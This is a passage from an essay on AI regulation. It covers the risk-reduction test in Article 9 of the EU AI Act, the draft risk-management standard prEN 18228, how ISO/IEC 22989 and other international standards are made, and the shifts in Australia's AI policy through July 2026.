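| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | Parliament: "as far as technically feasible" | Parliament's wording, nearly unchanged, 9(5)(a) |
| Final judgment | "Judged acceptable" | Parliament: "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable", 9(5) |
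| Outside help with the judgment | Not mentioned | Parliament: experts and stakeholders where relevant | Left out |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Parliament: weigh measures against them | Left out |

The test no longer includes AFAP, the main target of the 2023 article. The article probably had little to do with the change, because Parliament had adopted the replacement wording in June 2023, two months before the article came out. The working paper, however, had been available since 2021.

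The new wording may not be much more lenient. "Technically feasible" does not refer to cost, and the €900,000 precaution in the example is feasible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had noticed this problem in Parliament's draft. They thought lawyers could soften the phrase by reading it with the references to reasonableness elsewhere in the article. The negotiators then removed two of the most helpful passages, the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the weighing of benefits. A lawyer arguing for reasonableness now has to rely on "appropriate" measures, an "appropriate balance" and the Council's limit in Article 9(3).

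Read literally, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce would then fall outside it, although caution matters most for such risks. A court could avoid that result by holding that a warning to users almost always reduces a risk a little, or by relying on the separate requirement that the system's overall residual risk be acceptable.

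Article 9 includes neither the participation that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted nor ALARP. The Act still refers to the state of the art, but the reference has moved to Article 8, which applies to all the requirements for high-risk systems.

### How scholars read Article 9(5)

Scholars disagree about which test the adopted text contains. *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* treats the test as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires providers to keep reducing risk until further steps would be grossly disproportionate. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would presumably welcome that reading, but Article 9 never mentions gross disproportion.

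Other scholars think that dropping AFAP allowed ordinary cost–benefit analysis, partly because the Act also aims to support innovation. Under their reading, the provider in the invented example would not have to spend €500,000 on the precaution, but it would under ALARP with a factor of three.

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers argues that important provisions of the Act are not truly risk-based, though the Act contains the tools to correct this. Ebers also thinks that the Act generally doesn't allow a system's risks to be weighed against its usefulness. If so, a tool that detects cancer gets no more leeway than one that decides which employees receive a bonus. A provider might partly avoid this by counting any loss of usefulness as part of a precaution's cost. That would bring back the fourth negligence factor for individual precautions, but it would not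 let the provider argue that the whole system is useful enough to justify its remaining risk.

ALARP is a sensible interpretation because it fits the Act's protective purpose better than plain cost–benefit analysis and is easier to apply than a literal reading of "technically feasible". But the Act's text alone probably can't settle how much risk may remain, and a court could reasonably choose another interpretation.

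### The draft European standard

Some lawyers have left the question to the technical standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 has almost the same sentence about medical devices.

The draft does regulate how a provider sets its criteria. The table of contents of *AI Risk Management* (2026), the edition published by the German standards body DIN, lists a management policy for setting them and separate processes for individual risks and overall residual risk. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, including the scope and strength of each right. The annex is labelled "informative", so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

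This division of labour is reasonable because the standard has to cover uses as different as exam grading and border control, and no single number would suit them all. But a provider could follow the process carefully and still choose a lenient limit. If the Commission accepts the standard, that provider may also be presumed to comply with Article 9. An authority could challenge the result, but it would have to explain why the limit was wrong without a figure to cite from either the Act or the standard.

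The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 may also provide for less outside participation than an earlier version did. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a companion draft, quotes a note from the earlier version, under which checks on risks to fundamental rights could include consulting people who might be affected and the bodies that enforce those rights. The May 2026 draft omits the note from the same definition, though the committee may have moved the point elsewhere.

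The draft went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, eight months before the first high-risk duties begin. The schedule could easily slip. The companion draft on quality management failed its vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation.

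## Who writes the rules, and what should Australia do?

Before a committee can write a standard on managing AI risk, its members have to agree on what words such as "bias" and "reliability" mean. A foundational standard defines these terms for later standards. Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published the first global foundational standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022.

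Bello y Villarino's *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines the voluntary ISO/IEC text. He calls it a "paramount example" of para-regulation because he expects future AI law to develop within the limits it sets. He also considers the ISO/IEC work the only international effort to have produced a text of global character. That seems to overlook UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, though the recommendation does not define AI, and definitions are the part of a text that later rules can most easily borrow.

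### How a vocabulary turns into a rule

*Standardisation, Trust and Democratic Principles* (2023), a report Bello y Villarino co-wrote for the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, describes an "anchoring" effect. Technical committees build more detailed standards on the definitions in a foundational standard. The same definitions then appear in policy papers and laws, sometimes without anyone noticing where they came from. The shared vocabulary becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which puts a government that wants its own definition at a growing disadvantage. Its companies may have to work with two sets of terms, and foreign buyers may not accept its tests.

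A voluntary standard can also gain force through government purchasing and trade rules. If a government buys only AI systems that meet a standard, firms that depend on government contracts have to follow it. World Trade Organization rules tell national standards bodies to base their product standards on international ones, unless those would be "ineffective or inappropriate". The 2023 report warns that a country could have to accept AI that meets the international standard but not its own. The exception gives the country some room to refuse, but it might have to defend its decision in a trade dispute.

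ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". An employer who buys a hiring tool is a stakeholder and may expect only that it works quickly and cheaply. Rejected applicants are stakeholders too, but the definition does not settle whose expectations come first. The standard mentions human rights once, as an optional consideration. A parliament that wanted "trustworthy" to mean "respects rights" would have to depart from a definition that engineers and auditors might already be using.

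There is some evidence of anchoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* reports that the American AI Risk Management Framework draws heavily on ISO/IEC's terminology standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this voluntary framework in January 2023. But Bello y Villarino and his co-authors found that the standard and the framework list the same attributes of trustworthiness, which they take as a sign of American influence on the standard. The two texts were being prepared at the same time, so the overlap alone cannot show which one anchored the other.

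The AI Act is a harder case for the theory because its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, not the one in ISO/IEC 22989. The OECD's text isn't binding either, so this still supports the general idea that voluntary definitions shape law. But it also suggests that ISO/IEC 22989 has competitors and that lawmakers can still choose among them.

### Who sits on the committees

Bello y Villarino argues that the arrangements for making these standards are "far from ideal", both in who is represented and in how decisions are made. He thinks this matters more because the major powers may clash over AI rules.

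ISO's members are national standards bodies, nearly all of them non-governmental, and each has one vote. But according to the 2023 report, a body has to be active in a working group to vote there, most decisions are made by consensus, and the support for almost all decisions comes from a handful of countries. Company employees do most of the work. Large firms can send teams of experts, while academics and campaigners often struggle to find the time and money to take part. A small country may therefore be unable to afford to use its vote.

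The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works differently because its members are states, each with an equal vote. Poorer countries have more say there, but often only in choosing between proposals from the EU, the United States and China. The report warns that sponsors may win these countries' votes for reasons unrelated to a proposal's merits, and that some voters may lack the expertise to fully understand what they are supporting.

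Formal positions can also mislead about who has influence. The American standards body ANSI held the secretariat for the foundational standard, which according to the report was a more important role in directing the work than chairing the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The chair went to Wael Diab, a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei, which looked like a victory for China. The US government also intervened directly at the ITU in 2021, organising opposition to proposed standards that it said would allow abusive facial recognition.

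The balance has since shifted, according to Tom Barrett, a researcher at the same centre. The United States Studies Centre's *Report calls for reinforcing international standards bodies* summarises his finding that China has steadily participated more and taken on more leadership roles, while the United States and its allies have become less involved. He wants to reform the standards bodies and give their technical experts more support, because the world needs standards bodies that work.

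### The case for leaving it to the experts

Defenders of standards bodies usually start by citing these bodies' speed and expertise. *Generative AI and international standardization* argues that law struggles to keep up with technology because lawmakers lack specialist knowledge and take years to negotiate complex rules. It contrasts lawmakers with ISO and IEC.

Both standard-setting and legislation on AI have been slow. The working group behind ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard, started in 2017 and took about five years to publish it. The EU took about three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it, not counting the Commission's earlier preparation. The European standards for the Act are late.

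Expertise is a better argument, at least for some questions. Engineers know more than members of parliament about measuring a system's error rate, but that knowledge does not help them decide whether it is worse for a fraud detector to miss a cheat or to accuse an honest person.

A third argument is that standards let companies work across borders. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), says standards can help bridge differences between countries' diverging AI laws. The ICC represents businesses, which would save money, but buyers in small countries would also benefit because more products would be available to them. But a standard is useful because everyone uses it, which also makes a bad definition hard to abandon, so people who were absent when the committee wrote it have little chance of changing it later.

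These are reasons for a wider range of people to take part before a standard is fixed, and for lawmakers to decide deliberately which definitions to adopt. Parliaments would not have to write the technical vocabularies themselves.

### Five governments compared

The 2023 report compares how five governments use standards and law. The United States had no general AI statute and relied on voluntary standards. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to use standards developed with industry where they could. According to the report, purchasing rules might make such standards compulsory in practice. The EU chose a binding law and left much of the detail to harmonised standards.

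China combined national planning with local experiments. By July 2021 its standards organisations had issued, approved, researched or planned 215 AI standards. The government also let some places try out rules for specific uses, such as speech technology and robotics in Hefei and self-driving vehicles in Deqing County. Japan and Canada relied little on standards. Japan preferred broad goals to detailed rules and trusted its companies to meet them. Canada had a binding directive on automated decisions in federal agencies, and a bill before its parliament would have covered private companies as well.

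| Government | Approach described in 2023 | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Voluntary standards, possibly spread by government purchasing | Still no comprehensive AI law in March 2026 |
| EU | Binding law supported by standards, expected by 2024 | Law adopted in 2024; standards late and high-risk duties postponed |
| China | National plans, local experiments and rules for specific technologies | A growing role in international standards bodies |
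| Japan | Broad goals and trust in companies | A new AI law, but still voluntary guidance for industry |
| Canada | Binding rules for federal agencies, with a private-sector bill pending | The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued |

The report was right about the direction of American policy and the date of the AI Act. Its account of Japan also holds up reasonably well. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) count Japan among the Asian countries with new AI laws, but they say governments passed these laws mainly to give themselves powers to act when necessary.

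The report's section on Canada, "The first to regulate", is now its most outdated. It cited Canada as proof to Australia that a middle-sized economy could regulate AI by law. After the bill failed, Canada's directive for federal agencies still supported that claim, but nothing comparable covered private companies. The report also described growing American and European cooperation on standards that would reflect liberal values. If Barrett is right that Western involvement has declined, that cooperation did not produce the lasting lead in standards bodies that Washington wanted.

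### Five options for Australia

Australia is a small developer of AI and buys most of its systems from elsewhere. It has little power to set global rules, but it can decide which foreign rules to follow. The 2023 report gave the government five options, some of which it could combine:

1. Do nothing new, and let courts develop the law case by case. Australia would keep its access to AI from every country, but companies would not know where they stood.
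2. Promote a voluntary framework such as NIST's and join Western initiatives. This would give people little protection in a country without a national bill of rights.
3. Favour AI that meets chosen standards, for instance through public purchasing or by limiting the liability of companies that comply. Protection would improve, but buyers would have fewer systems to choose from.
4. Leave regulation to the states and learn from the results. Western Australia might concentrate on autonomous machines and Victoria on human rights, at the risk of conflicting rules within one national market.
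5. Pass binding rules, by following Canada, aligning with the EU or starting with sectors such as mining and higher education, where Australia has weight.

An example from mining shows a possible drawback of the third option. Suppose Australia favours a standard that requires properly recorded tests in real conditions. A Chinese company that has developed mining robots in Africa without such records must pay to retest them or stay out of the Australian market. The standard may keep out a dangerous machine, but if the robots are safe, it may leave miners doing dangerous work that the robots could have done.

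The authors describe themselves as "agnostic" about the choice. They assumed that the government did not want a broad new AI law, an assumption that looked wrong for a time in 2024 but eventually proved right.

### Would the European model work?

Aligning with the EU means more than copying the text of the AI Act. The working paper *What role for standards and assurance in regulating artificial intelligence in Australia?* considers whether a European standards-based approach is desirable for the country. APO lists it under the names of Bello y Villarino and Fiona Haines, another researcher at the ADM+S centre.

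The main practical obstacle is that the AI Act relies on a European network of standards bodies, certifiers and product rules built to serve a single market, and Australia has no equivalent (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023, *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*). The submission adds that even Europe's system may not be easy to adapt to AI, and refers to a separate submission by Fraser and other ADM+S researchers on this point.

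Kimberlee Weatherall led the submission, and Bello y Villarino was one of 27 contributing authors. According to the submission, not every contributor necessarily agrees with every comment.

The centre gave "qualified support" to a risk-based approach, in which companies identify and reduce risks before they release a system. The qualification is significant because companies need to face some consequence if they don't reduce those risks, and the submission found that some harms from AI had no legal remedy in Australia. Where a remedy did exist, people often had to go through mediation or an overworked regulator. Europe's AI rules add to data-protection and other laws that already give people ways to complain. If Australia imported only the risk assessments, companies might produce the paperwork and change little else.

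Weatherall and colleagues therefore wanted more routes to enforcement, including class actions and cases brought by advocacy groups. Because a victim may be unable to prove that a poor risk assessment caused the harm, they suggested that the law might have to shift the burden of proof to the company. They expected lawsuits to remain rare but thought the possibility of one would change how firms behave. This is plausible, though they did not estimate how large the effect would be in their submission.

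They also saw a problem in letting companies classify their own systems, because the developer or user of a system often knows most about its risks but has a reason to understate them. Fixed categories can also go wrong. For example, a government can restore benefits it cut by mistake, but by then the person may have lost their home. The submission suggested publishing some risk assessments, or giving each type of system a default rating that a company could lower only by showing that its own system was safer.

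Government use of AI seemed a good place to start, because people cannot avoid taxation or public services and governments can set conditions in their own contracts. But officials first have to know which systems they use. The New South Wales Ombudsman started a project to map automated decision-making across state departments, agencies and local councils because the public had little information about when and how they used it. APO lists Bello y Villarino, Jenny Van Der Arend and Scarlet Wilcock among the resulting report's authors.

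### The rise and fall of the guardrails

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. On the same day the Australian government published the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which gave all organisations practical guidance they could use immediately. Each document had ten guardrails, as Davis explained in *How new AI guardrails can clean messy AI market*, and together they were supposed to set clear expectations along the whole AI supply chain.

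The proposal is a good example of para-regulation because a voluntary international standard was shaping an Australian law before Parliament had seen a bill. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024), the government wanted the mandatory guardrails to align with this standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, and to work alongside the AI Act and Canada's bill.

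No bill followed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, it feared discouraging innovation and preferred to use existing laws that apply to any technology. In October the government issued more voluntary guidance. Its National AI Plan then relied mainly on existing law, along with a new AI Safety Institute and transparency measures for public agencies.

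In March 2026, Bello y Villarino and Fraser criticised this course in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*. They accept that regulators face a dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. A technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, but expensive to change afterwards. They object that Australia chose to rely on existing law without fixing its known weaknesses. AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, so it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a harm. Courts have had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. Meanwhile, government agencies must deal with at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory state and federal policies on their own use of AI.

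They also dispute the claim that light-touch regulation gives businesses certainty. Australia dropped the guardrails around the time Donald Trump returned to the White House, and they ask whether a new American president in 2028 would change Australian policy again. The timing does not prove that Washington caused the change, since the Productivity Commission had domestic economic reasons for its advice. Still, a company that prepared for the 2024 proposal had good reason to find Australian policy unpredictable.

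In a commentary for The Policymaker, Bello y Villarino argued that governments should also plan to use AI themselves when making policy, especially to model what might happen in complex systems.

### A new course in July 2026

Policy changed again four months after the March article. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new national standards for AI and an Office of AI within his department. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, reports that Parliament is due to legislate the standards early in 2027. The announced duties mostly concern data centres. Large operators would have to underwrite their own power supply, avoid raising household electricity prices and keep their water use low.

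The word "standards" can refer to voluntary or binding rules. ISO/IEC 22989 is voluntary, but Legal 500, a guide to law firms and national laws, describes the planned Australian Standards for AI as mandatory. Matulionyte nevertheless sees Australia as choosing softer standards and coordination over hard regulation, because the government has not revived the guardrails for high-risk AI. Both descriptions can be right, since a binding rule on a data centre's water use does not help someone whom a hiring tool has wrongly rejected.

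The government released priorities for consumer safety in AI on 20 July, and a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was appointed on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The law firm lists copyright, consumer protection, deepfakes, national security and cyber security among the areas where further AI-specific reform is possible. In *Australia goes again with world leading AI strategy* (2026), Howell also expects guardrails on the public sector's use of AI, but describes the overall approach as "strategy-plus-standards" and largely technology-neutral, unlike the AI Act.

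Australia has moved from the 2023 report's second option towards a narrow version of its fifth, with binding rules for one part of the industry. Members of parliament will be able to debate and amend these standards, which they never could with ISO/IEC 22989. But if the new law relies on international standards to define its technical terms, ISO and IEC committees could still decide much of what it means.
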